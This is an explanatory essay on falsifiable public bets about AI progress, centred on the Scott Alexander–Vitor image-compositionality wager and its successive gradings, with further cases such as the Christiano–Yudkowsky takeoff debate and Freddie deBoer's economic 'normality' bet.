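# Bets on AI progress as a test of forecasts and a guard against goalpost-shifting

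## What is a falsifiable bet on AI progress, and what is claimed for it?

A falsifiable bet on AI progress is a wager between people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and how soon. The two sides write down in advance which observable outcome, by which date, would prove each of them wrong. They usually also name a judge and put up some money. Bloggers, researchers and forecasters have made a number of these wagers in public since the early 2020s, partly out of impatience with a debate that tends to rely on terms nobody can check. Two people can argue for years about whether a program "really understands" a sentence or only matches patterns, or whether a given weakness will go away with the next model or needs a wholly new idea, without either of them having to give way.

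One of the best documented of these bets began in June 2022, in the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its author, Scott Alexander, bet a reader who goes by Vitor $100 that AI image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. Alexander announced a victory after three months but had to retract it. A second grading, after nineteen months, also went against him. After three years he won, and Vitor conceded. While the bet was still open, Vitor wrote a short defence of betting as a way to argue about AI. His claims for it are modest, which makes them better to examine than the grander claims people sometimes make for betting.

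### A raven, a key and a disagreement

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that produces pictures from a written description (the "prompt"), and Alexander was trying to design stained-glass windows with it. He asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. As he recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, the results ranged from a library with a stained-glass window in it to a creature half human and half raven. A simpler prompt, for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table, went wrong in the same way, with most of the colours and solids present but in the wrong arrangement.

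The missing skill is called compositionality. In image generation, it means combining the parts of a description in the stated relations, so that when the prompt asks for an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick, the lipstick ends up on the fox. Alexander wrote that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of the trouble, and he expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research".

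Vitor thought this naive. In the comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that a program cannot get the meaning of such a sentence right without some internal model of the world, and that DALL-E's lack of one was a fundamental problem. He saw the same weakness in the language models of the day, which he thought did well only when the user asked for something loose, such as poetry or a fanciful story. Truly solving the problem looked to him "AI-complete", a computer science term for a problem as hard as general intelligence itself. On that view, ordinary improvements would never be enough to draw the raven with its key correctly, and doing so would require a machine that could think.

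Vitor's second complaint was about Alexander's record. Two years earlier, Alexander had predicted language models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in about two years, and Vitor asked where they were. Alexander replied that he had written "about", that he had called the guess irresponsible when he made it, that models with 10 trillion parameters now existed, and that 100 trillion might still arrive before "about two years" stopped being a fair description. Vitor looked into it and objected that the 10-trillion models were not dense networks like GPT, so the figure made them seem more impressive than they were. They could not settle the dispute because nobody had specified in 2020 how long "about two years" lasts or which parameters count.

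In *My Bet*, published soon after on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander based his confidence on his reading of recent history. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the language-model approach, had published a list of easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another. Alexander put nine of them to a later OpenAI model, an advanced version of GPT-3, and counted five to seven acceptable answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. He tried a similar question alongside each to check that OpenAI had not patched Marcus's examples by hand. He also gave the newer model six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it four and a half out of six.

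Alexander inferred a pattern from this, though he presented it only as an induction. A critic finds a task that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger program of the same kind does it a year or two later, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. He expected a future DALL-E 3, much larger but otherwise much the same, to fix the errors in the pictures. He did not think the pattern refuted Marcus. He conceded that one could fix a crude chatbot complaint by complaint and still have nothing like a human mind.

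The two men disagreed about whether scaled-up pattern-matching turns into understanding, and about whether the pictures would soon be accurate. A bet can settle only the second, shallower disagreement. Its result bears on the first to the extent that the two views predicted different pictures.

### How the two men turned the claim into terms

Vitor had offered to bet and had asked for ideas on "operationalization", which means turning a vague claim into a measurement that somebody can carry out and judge. For example, the claim "AI cannot understand how the parts of a sentence fit together" becomes a measurement when somebody specifies which sentences to use, which AI to test, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success.

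Alexander first proposed a bet on a single image. He offered $100, or another amount if Vitor preferred, that an AI could produce the stained-glass woman with her raven and key before 2025. He called the date a compromise, longer than the few months he had mentioned and probably shorter than the wait for general intelligence that Vitor had in mind. Vitor asked for a day or two to consider whether this addressed the core issue as he saw it, then demanded more variety. The AI would have to succeed on three of five prompts of similar complexity, from different domains and with the concepts stacked in different ways. As an example, he suggested two interacting objects, each with two relevant properties.

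Alexander then wrote five prompts, each with a style, a setting and at least one relation that is easy to get wrong:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
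- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

The remaining terms are what forecasters call resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins a bet. On 1 June 2025, the two men would give the prompts to whichever image model Alexander judged to be the best at that point. They would generate ten images per prompt, the number DALL-E 2 returned when they made the bet. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten images had the scene "correct in every particular", a rule Vitor came to think was too lenient. Alexander would win if at least three prompts passed, and Vitor would win otherwise. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog whoever won.

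The bettors also needed a judge in case they disagreed about whether a picture was correct. They chose Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI and statistics, with a reader called Cassander as backup. They included a clause on access because in 2022 companies kept many of their best image models private. If neither man could use the leading model or find someone who could, they would look at the companies' public demonstrations, which they described in the terms as rigged, and see whether they could agree that one bettor was obviously right. If they couldn't agree, no money would change hands.

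The terms of the bet were careful for something two strangers drew up in a comment section, but they left gaps. Another reader asked how the two bettors would score an image that followed the grammar of a prompt in an unexpected way. If a prompt asks for a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, can the man be the one wearing the hat? The terms didn't cover this case, so the people who later graded the pictures had to decide for themselves.

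### The stake and the odds

The loser of the bet was to pay $100. Alexander stated that sum in his terms of June 2022 and again three years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, where he asked Vitor for the money. Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI models and that later graded some of the pictures, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but did not explain the figure.

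The amount matters less than the ratio between the two stakes, because the ratio carries information about what each side believes. Suppose a bettor risks a stake *a* to win the other side's stake *b*, and thinks the chance of winning is *p*. With probability *p* the bettor gains *b*; with probability 1 − *p* the bettor loses *a*. The expected gain is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*,

and this is zero when *p* equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), one's own stake divided by both stakes together. That number is the implied probability: the lowest chance of winning at which the odds are worth accepting, for someone who cares only about expected money. Below it the bet loses money on average; above it the bet makes money.

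With $100 on each side, the implied probability is 100 / 200, or 50 per cent, for both men. By accepting, Alexander indicated that he thought a pass at least as likely as not, and Vitor indicated the reverse. (These probabilities assume that the bet would be settled, since the clause on access allowed for a draw.) Even stakes do not show how far above 50 per cent either man put his chances of winning. Alexander would have expected to gain $40 on average if he put his chances at 70 per cent, and $2 if he put them at 51 per cent, so he could have accepted the bet in either case. What the two men wrote suggests that both were a good deal surer than 50 per cent.

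Uneven stakes give more information about the bettors' forecasts than even stakes do. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and receives $25,000 if there is one. His implied probability of a crash is 5 / 30, or 16.67 per cent, which is also the figure they give. He may well think a crash unlikely and still have good reason to bet on it. Marcus needs to think the chance of no crash is at least 25 / 30, or 83.33 per cent, because the two implied probabilities in a bet always add up to one.

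The pair also had to define a crash, which they found hard because many possible measures can fall for unrelated reasons. They settled on three revenue thresholds, for OpenAI, Anthropic and the data-centre business of the chip maker Nvidia, and at least two of the three must be met. The structure is similar to that of the five prompts, where the result also depends on a count across several indicators rather than on any single one.

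*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet at steeper odds between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Treating the donations as ordinary stakes, Brundage needs a 20 / 22 chance of winning, about 91 per cent, for his side to be worth taking, while Marcus needs only about 9 per cent. They explain that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Unlike the bet between Alexander and Vitor, this one therefore lets an outsider see that one party has committed himself to near-certainty.

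### Three years of grading

DALL-E 2 set the baseline in June 2022, when it got none of the five prompts right. Alexander graded strictly, rejecting an image of a farmer in front of a cathedral because the prompt had put the farmer inside. In other images, the astronaut rather than the fox wore the lipstick, or the two had merged into one animal.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won. With help from researchers, employees and testers, he had run the prompts through several newer models. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five, Google's PARTI two (it got a third right in its eleventh image, one too late), and Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 zero. He forgot to test Midjourney. Google did not let Imagen depict people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, without consulting Vitor. He counted Imagen's pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct.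 Accepting the basketball picture was generous, since the supposed farmer was a robot wearing a small hat, but Alexander reasoned that asking for a robot had complicated the request. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, as he pointed out, so if he judged the pictures correctly, an AI that could win the bet existed before he made it.

Many readers did not see in the pictures what he saw. The dispute led Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, to show the pictures to his company's raters. Surge first asked some of them to guess the prompt behind an image. Nobody guessed that the fox wore lipstick, that the llama's bell was on its tail, or that the basketball player was a farmer in a cathedral. This is a good check because viewers who already know the prompt tend to find it in the picture. Surge's own writer admitted to missing at first that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand and was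 not really held by it.

Ten raters then judged each image against its prompt. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten approving the best image. They split five to five on the llama, and some were unsure whether the round object at its rear was a bell. The other three prompts failed. Counting the llama as a pass would have given Imagen only two out of five, so the tie did not affect the result. Surge also had twenty raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 directly. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much narrower gap than in Alexander's scoring, which gave Imagen three and DALL-E 2 zero. On 8 October 2022 Alexander withdrew his claim on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page, and the bet continued.

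In December 2022, Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, opened a question on whether a model would win the bet during 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. The question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), drew 85 forecasters and shows a community forecast of 90 per cent, but it resolved as No. Alexander reports a lower figure, 62 per cent, from prediction markets on the same event, and says some traders were very angry.

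The grading that disappointed them is the most thorough of the series. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, had five raters grade ten images per prompt from each of the two models. All fifty of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine of ten images correct for the cat and two of ten for the farmer. Most of the other farmer images failed because the basketball was orange. None of its llamas had a bell on or near the tail, and none of its ravens had a key. The cat prompt was ambiguous about who should wear the hat, and most raters thought the cat should.

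DALL-E 3 nearly passed the astronaut prompt. In one image the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox wore lipstick. Chen again showed the pictures to people who had not seen the prompt. One described the first fox as floating. One viewer thought a cherry was coming out of the second fox's mouth, and another saw a tongue. If either image had clearly shown the astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 3 would have had its third pass and Alexander would have been close to collecting his money seventeen months early.

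In late 2024, people claimed that Google's Imagen 3 had met the bet's terms. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the model passed on four of the five prompts, all but the raven, with only four images per prompt. Alexander, grading a similar claim from that December, accepted three: the cat, the farmer and, finally, the llama. He thought the raven picture was not stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Three passes would have been enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for an independent ruling, and this time he let the deadline pass.

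On 1 June 2025 a reader helped Alexander run the prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right on the first attempt, including the styles. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He had a small doubt about the colour of the basketball, but accepted it as red because the whole image had a yellow tint. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* reports that Vitor also conceded but objected to how Alexander had handled the terms and the announcements, and that Alexander apologised. Marcus thought the bet was a poor test of compositionality, but granted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won it.

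The totals don't show that some prompts were passed much earlier than others. Among the gradings in the table below, the cat failed only with DALL-E 2. Alexander disagreed with Surge's raters about Imagen's llama. The raven first passed with ChatGPT 4o. So did the fox in these gradings, although the LessWrong writer had already counted it as a pass for Imagen 3.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge) | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander, Gwern) |
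|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cat in top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama with bell | no | yes | split 5 to 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Fox in lipstick | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Farmer with ball | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The pictures bore out Alexander's expectation on the wagered question, but much later than the few months he had first predicted. By the independent gradings it took more than nineteen months, and the undisputed pass came after thirty-six. The bet's deadline allowed six times as long as even a loose reading of "a few months", and he needed a good part of that time.

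### What Vitor claimed for betting

After Alexander's premature announcement in 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay criticising the bet. Vitor replied in the comments, identifying himself as the mysterious person in question, and said he did not see why his credentials mattered. He then explained what he thought a bet was for.

Vitor began by conceding that a bet like this one is "obviously not meant to settle the question scientifically". Nobody should expect five pictures to decide whether neural networks understand language, and a critic who points out that they do not is agreeing with him. He did hold that even a sloppy bet gives "some sort of signal", but he did not say how strong.

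His first positive claim is that betting helps people state their intuitions in a falsifiable way. The term "falsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. No number of favourable observations can prove a general theory, but a single genuine counterexample can refute it. A theory that is compatible with every possible outcome gives us no basis for predicting which one will occur.

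By this standard, neither man's belief was falsifiable as first stated. Alexander believed that AI would come to draw such scenes, but he set no date, so he could always ask for one more year. Vitor believed that AI would not truly solve the problem short of general intelligence. One success could refute that, but only if somebody had said beforehand what a true solution was. Otherwise Vitor could dismiss any picture as luck, or as too easy. The contract's deadline made Alexander's forecast falsifiable, and its list of prompts, with a threshold of three, did the same for Vitor's.

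The outcome of a bet refutes the loser's written prediction, but the loser may still hold the view behind it, arguing that the prediction did not strictly follow from that view. Vitor could lose $100 and still believe that real mastery of composition is AI-complete. A single outcome also does not refute a probability. Someone who takes an even bet because he thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of winning expects to lose four such bets in ten, so one loss does not show that his estimate was wrong. In Popper's sense, only a flat yes-or-no prediction can be refuted outright, and most people who bet hold less definite views.

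Vitor also claims that a bet makes it harder to shift the goalposts, which means changing what would count as success or failure once evidence has begun to come in. Alexander complains that AI critics do this when they answer each solved problem with a slightly harder one. Optimists can do it too, as Alexander did when he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. But the phrase "correct in every particular" had been on public record for three months, so readers could quote it to him, and he backed down. Vitor's claim should be tested by whether bets make goalpost-shifting harder, not by whether they prevent it entirely.

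Finally, Vitor thought a bet was best understood as something like the "playful, exploratory phase of scientific research", in which he was trying to make his own intuitions a bit more precise. Methodologists distinguish exploratory research, which forms and sharpens hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. Vitor was describing what the bet did for him, although a contract with a deadline, a threshold and a judge looks at first sight more like confirmatory research. He had some evidence that the bet had clarified his thinking. In the same comment, he wrote that shortly after agreeing to the terms he had realised they made the AI's job too easy. He did not try to withdraw, so he remained committed to terms that did not quite express what he meant.

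## Does having to agree on a bet make a vague disagreement testable?

Vitor worked out part of what he meant by composition while negotiating the terms with Alexander. If his experience is typical, much of the benefit of a bet comes from the negotiation, before anyone knows who won. Other people who tried to write bets about AI left good records of their negotiations, including some that mostly failed.

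A bet needs an event to which the two sides give different probabilities. If one side gives it probability *p* and the other a lower probability *r*, both can accept any odds whose implied probability *q* lies between the two. By the expected-gain formula in the previous section, the first side expects to gain (*p* − *q*) × *S* and the second (*q* − *r*) × *S*, where *S* is the sum of both stakes. When *p* equals *r*, they have no reason to bet on the event, however much they disagree about everything else. So each side has to look for an observation that it expects and the other does not. This is harder than it sounds, because people who argue about AI are more used to explaining why an opponent is wrong than to naming what they expect to see by a given month.

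Once someone proposes an observation to settle a bet, each side looks for ways it could lose while being right about the world. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill did this publicly on X in about two days. They disagreed about whether AI would soon cause "explosive" economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out how they defined that word. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per head is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year earlier.

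The comparison with a peak comes from a post by Moll, who is betting against fast growth. Suppose output per head falls from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and recovers to 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3 per cent in that year, although the country is still poorer than before the recession. Without the comparison with a peak, Moll would lose the bet because of an ordinary rebound. MacAskill posted a clause that only humans count in "per head". If official statistics included AI systems in the population, output could rise sharply while output per head fell, and he would lose even though the growth he predicted had happened. Each man removed a measurement error that would have counted against him, and the resulting proxy is probably fairer than either would have written alone.

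The two sides must also agree on a date and a probability. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, which implies a probability of 20 per cent. If MacAskill thinks the chance is 30 per cent and Moll thinks it is 5 per cent, MacAskill expects to gain $5,000 and Moll expects to gain $7,500. Three more people joined on the same terms, which brought the total to $60,000 against $240,000.

Most bets take longer to negotiate. The economist Bryan Caplan spent about a month agreeing on one with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first summarises their disagreement. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expects its effects to take decades to spread, as electricity's did. Caplan then calls this summary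 "vague poetry" and gives the literal wording of the bet, which has a deadline at the end of 2044.

### Three bets in three years

Moll and Caplan had opponents willing to bet, but the longest attempt to get AI researchers to bet routinely suggests that such people are rare. In 2018 Kurt Bollacker of the Long Now Foundation and two Google scientists, Praveen Paritosh and Chris Welty, started a column in *AI Magazine* called "The AI Bookie". Their opening piece, *Place Your Bets*, invited predictions about AI that a judge could settle clearly when they came due. It discouraged bets that were too general to evaluate or about a single institution or person, since the aim was to give the research community useful feedback.

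Three years later Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, in *Betting on bets*, took stock. Everyone they spoke to approved of scientific betting and almost nobody sent them a bet. The column had printed ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and asked for challengers, and none came forward. In all that time it had published three full bets:

- whether voice would become the standard way of using a computer, the subject of *The Future of Voice Interfaces to Intelligent Assistants*;
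- whether an autonomous weapon would take control from its operator, in *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?*;
- whether machine learning would stop needing people to label its training data, the question that Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Bookie*, took up.

The editors admit that they got all three bets by pressuring people in person. One of the editors was a bettor in the first. The magazine's editor recruited the second pair at a symposium. For the third, the bookies used an hour of a conference workshop to hand out ideas, split the participants into groups and have them draft arguments for each side. One group had enough energy to continue, and it took nearly a year to publish.

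The editors' account of the drafting supports Vitor. Each bet took several months, and the work differed from writing a joint paper because the authors disagreed and were trying to state exactly where. The editors write that this often changed the disagreement and eventually the positions of the people involved. This is direct testimony that negotiating a bet can sharpen a dispute before any result is in, but it covers only three cases and comes from people who were promoting the method, and they don't describe who changed their position or by how much.

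They suggest several reasons for the silence. A bettor runs what they call a 50 per cent chance of public shaming, which is unusual in a field that publishes almost nothing except successes. Researchers' careers also depend on papers and citations, and a bet brings little of that credit, even though the column was peer-reviewed. The reason most relevant to testability is that researchers find it hard to think of a controversial bet at all. Scientists learn to form a hypothesis and design an experiment that supports it, but nobody trains them to find where their expectations actually differ from a colleague's.

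The editors offered five ready-made topics to help. One was that within two years AI would be able to supply the fifth sentence of a story, given the first four. Another was that within three years very large models would prove too expensive for what they gained on specified problems. Both have a deadline, which is the easy part of a bet, but neither is testable yet because somebody still has to decide which score counts as solving the task and how much improvement justifies how much money. The editors knew this and asked whoever took a side to tighten the terms.

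The 2021 column gives no results for the three published bets, so it provides evidence about how people write bets but almost none about how bets turn out.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for something to bet on

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano spent many hours trying to find a bet on their disagreement about AI "takeoff", the passage from AI that matters modestly to AI that transforms or ends the world. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades. Christiano is an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Both wanted a bet badly enough that shyness or lack of credit cannot explain why they had trouble finding one. Christiano expected steep but continuous progress, with each year's systems a good deal more valuable than the last year's. Yudkowsky thought life might go on much as usual until a sudden jump.

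Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He was annoyed by the repeated claim that reality keeps surprising people who think as he does, and he thought that the claim, if true, had to show up as a difference in predictions. He suggested betting on benchmark scores one, two and five years ahead, investment in AI, the value of AI companies, and revenue from translation or self-driving cars. He also looked for measures that would capture the general pattern of a takeoff rather than one lucky detail, such as how many of ten listed quantities had a year with four times more change than any year before it.

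Yudkowsky replied that their accounts of AI progress began the same way and would diverge only near the end. He said both men knew the forecasting literature and would predict the next few years by extending existing trends for as long as they held. He also cared about different questions from Christiano, who wanted to bet on sums of money. Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert on how much people would invest in chip makers. He proposed that Christiano write down his view of the next five years, so that Yudkowsky could object wherever he disagreed and Christiano would earn credit for the rest.

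They got closest when they discussed particular products. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its growth would be closer to doubling each year than to a tenfold jump. He said he would be surprised if romantic chatbots passed $1 billion in annual revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on the roads. These opposing predictions were not yet a bet, because Yudkowsky worried that self-driving cars might earn $10 billion in some restricted niche with existing technology, and Christiano did not know what driving "freely" meant. Moll and MacAskill took two days to get past this stage, in which each side rejects proxies that could come out wrong for irrelevant reasons. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were still only drawing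 pictures of the future, though he counted that as progress. They did eventually agree on one bet, about when an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Christiano thought the difficulty of agreeing on a bet revealed an asymmetry. He based his view of the distant future on beliefs that also had consequences for the next year, and he was offering to have them checked, whereas Yudkowsky seemed unable to say where he expected to do better. Christiano added that if they really agreed about the near term, Yudkowsky should not claim in five years that the world had looked the way Yudkowsky said it would. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty followed from his view. He argued that after a jump such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, somebody can always find a measure on which progress was smooth, but he doubted that anyone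 could pick the right measure beforehand.

One reader defended Yudkowsky by comparing him to a physicist who can predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon but cannot name the year or describe the rocket. He added that Yudkowsky had repeatedly offered to bet against a whole portfolio of Christiano's predictions. A critic replied that Christiano would then take all the risk, and Yudkowsky would compare Christiano's record to a standard that only Yudkowsky knew.

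The critic has the stronger argument, since a person who finds the future hard to predict can still put numbers on that uncertainty. Suppose Christiano gives 90 per cent to the claim that translation revenue will stay within a certain range, and Yudkowsky, expecting more surprises, gives 70 per cent. They can then bet at any odds in between. One such question would tell them little, but fifty might show who had judged the uncertainty better. Without the numbers, "less predictable than you think" fits any outcome. The defender is right, though, that if two people give the same probability to everything observable before 2030, nothing observed before then favours either of them. Christiano could not then claim a run of smooth years as a victory, nor could Yudkowsky claim that events had embarrassed his opponents.

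### When opponents design a test together

Psychologists and economists use a more formal version of this procedure, called adversarial collaboration. Researchers with rival theories, often working with a neutral arbiter, design one study together, agree beforehand on what each theory predicts, and publish the result jointly. No money is at stake, but one participant told interviewers that his project had started as a bet with a close colleague.

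In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had worked on such projects. They wrote to 87 participants in 18 projects and got replies from 29, in 13 of the projects. Most found the work harder than their usual projects, mainly at the start, because they had to argue over definitions and methods. One said that everyone had to agree up front on what a good project looked like, instead of quarrelling afterwards over data that only one side had collected. Nobody rated the result as worse than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would want the right partner or question.

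The arbiters could see which methods each team would have chosen on its own, and they thought those methods would have produced confident, contradictory findings. Working with an opponent, the teams designed more careful tests and claimed less. Moll and MacAskill's definition of growth changed in the same way.

The survey's findings on whether people change their minds are less encouraging. About 34 per cent reported that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers coded as complicated. Some described meeting in the middle, or learning when their opponent's intuition held and when their own did. No one reported that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. It would be surprising if none of the 29 people in 13 contests had come off worse. Isch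 and colleagues suggest that the studies may rarely produce a clear winner, that the losers may have declined to answer, or that people may keep reasoning in their own favour even under these conditions.

The researchers also had no replies from anyone who had begun a collaboration and given up, so the figures describe only people who managed to agree on a test. That is a serious limit here, because the AI Bookie's experience suggests that most disagreements never lead to an agreed test. The answers are also recollections, as the researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after the collaboration.

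The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has tried the method on the danger from AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* announces the report by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and five colleagues. The report centres on forecasting, and its subtitle mentions both the "potential and pitfalls" of the approach. The choice of forecasts matters because people who disagree about a catastrophe decades away need nearer questions on which their views diverge, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had found that such questions can be hard to find.

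### Freddie deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, tired of what he regards as hysteria about AI, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay basically "normal" for three years. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose the economy because its statistics are more or less objective, whereas terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". He argued that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, the revolution should be visible in jobs, wages, prices and output.

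He listed seventeen conditions, which *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces in full. All of them must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18 per cent. Real GDP must be no more than 30 per cent below or 35 per cent above its February 2026 level. Employment in professional and business services must not have dropped by more than 35 per cent, and no Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational category may have lost half its jobs. Other conditions cover inflation, the stock market, profit margins, the wage advantage of graduates and several measures of inequality.

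The bounds are so wide that deBoer could still win his bet on "normality" if the economy grew at 10 per cent a year, since growth of 35 per cent in three years is about 10.5 per cent a year. In a comment under Kling's essay, he explained that unemployment had reached 15 per cent only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it difficult to set thresholds that another such catastrophe would not cross. He wanted a bet about AI, but the indicators measure the economy, so he could exclude most other causes only by setting limits so wide that large effects of AI would fall within them too.

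One condition has the opposite fault. The Bureau's occupational categories range from broad groups to narrow trades such as interpreters and translators. If a narrow one counts, deBoer could lose because a single small profession collapsed while the rest of the economy carried on. Kling thought the condition rash for this reason, and zeshen, who would otherwise bet on deBoer's side, made an exception for it. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, agreed. These are some of the probabilities in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which prices the conditions one by one:

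| Condition for 14 February 2029 | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| GDP within −30% to +35% | 86% |
| Jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three | 78% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all seventeen conditions would hold at 61 per cent in February 2026. If the five conditions above were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 34 per cent, so the traders seem to have expected the conditions to hold or fail together. That is reasonable if a single cause, rapid automation, would break many of them at once, but it also means that the seventeen conditions amount to far fewer than seventeen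 separate tests. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because these are play-money prices and some traders said they didn't know which categories the rule meant.

Alexander did not take the bet as offered. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, that effects this profound might take some years more, and that he would make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that he called this reply a "motte-and-bailey", which means making an extravagant claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The two still had no agreement on 18 February 2026, the date of the interview.

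Alexander's published probabilities make the charge look weak. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2034. He adds a "diffusion gap", the time until AI does half of those jobs, and gives only a 25 per cent chance that the gap is shorter than three years. Interpolating between his dates gives a little under 30 per cent for AGI by February 2029. If the gap is independent of the date, his chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by deBoer's deadline is about 7 per cent at most. His chance of winning would have been higher, because a smaller disruption could break some of the seventeen conditions, but he had no strong reason to expect a win. Even 2036 was not a safe date for him, because in the scenario he thinks most likely, AI takes over half of jobs only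 in the late 2030s.

In deBoer's defense, Alexander wrote those numbers down four months after the challenge. Alexander had also put his name to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with a faster timetable. He now distances himself from it, but an outsider could fairly have expected him to defend an early date. The three-year bet would have suited other opponents better. In the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believes that and thinks employers will act on it should find deBoer's terms attractive.

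The indicators measure neither the cause of any change nor what AI can do. Zeshen expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists predict, but expects the benchmarks to have less and less to do with the real world. In that case, deBoer would win his bet easily even though the enthusiasts were right about what AI can do. A commenter on Manifold complained that growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented but would still count as a win for him. The bet is testable, but it tests whether the whole economy is upended by early 2029, which is rather different from what deBoer and Alexander argue about.

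### Disagreements that resist betting

Kling's position shows why a bet's deadline matters. He gave deBoer about a 60 per cent chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to be passed within six to eight. So he would back deBoer at even odds while rejecting his scepticism. When two views differ only about later years, people who hold either one can take the same side of a bet with an early deadline. A late deadline restores the difference, as in Caplan's bet for 2044, but the result then comes too late for anyone who hoped to use it in deciding what to do about AI. Sometimes the two sides can find an earlier sign on which they differ, such as which of two products will succeed first. Christiano was right to press for one, but his experience suggests that the search can take many hours and yield very little.

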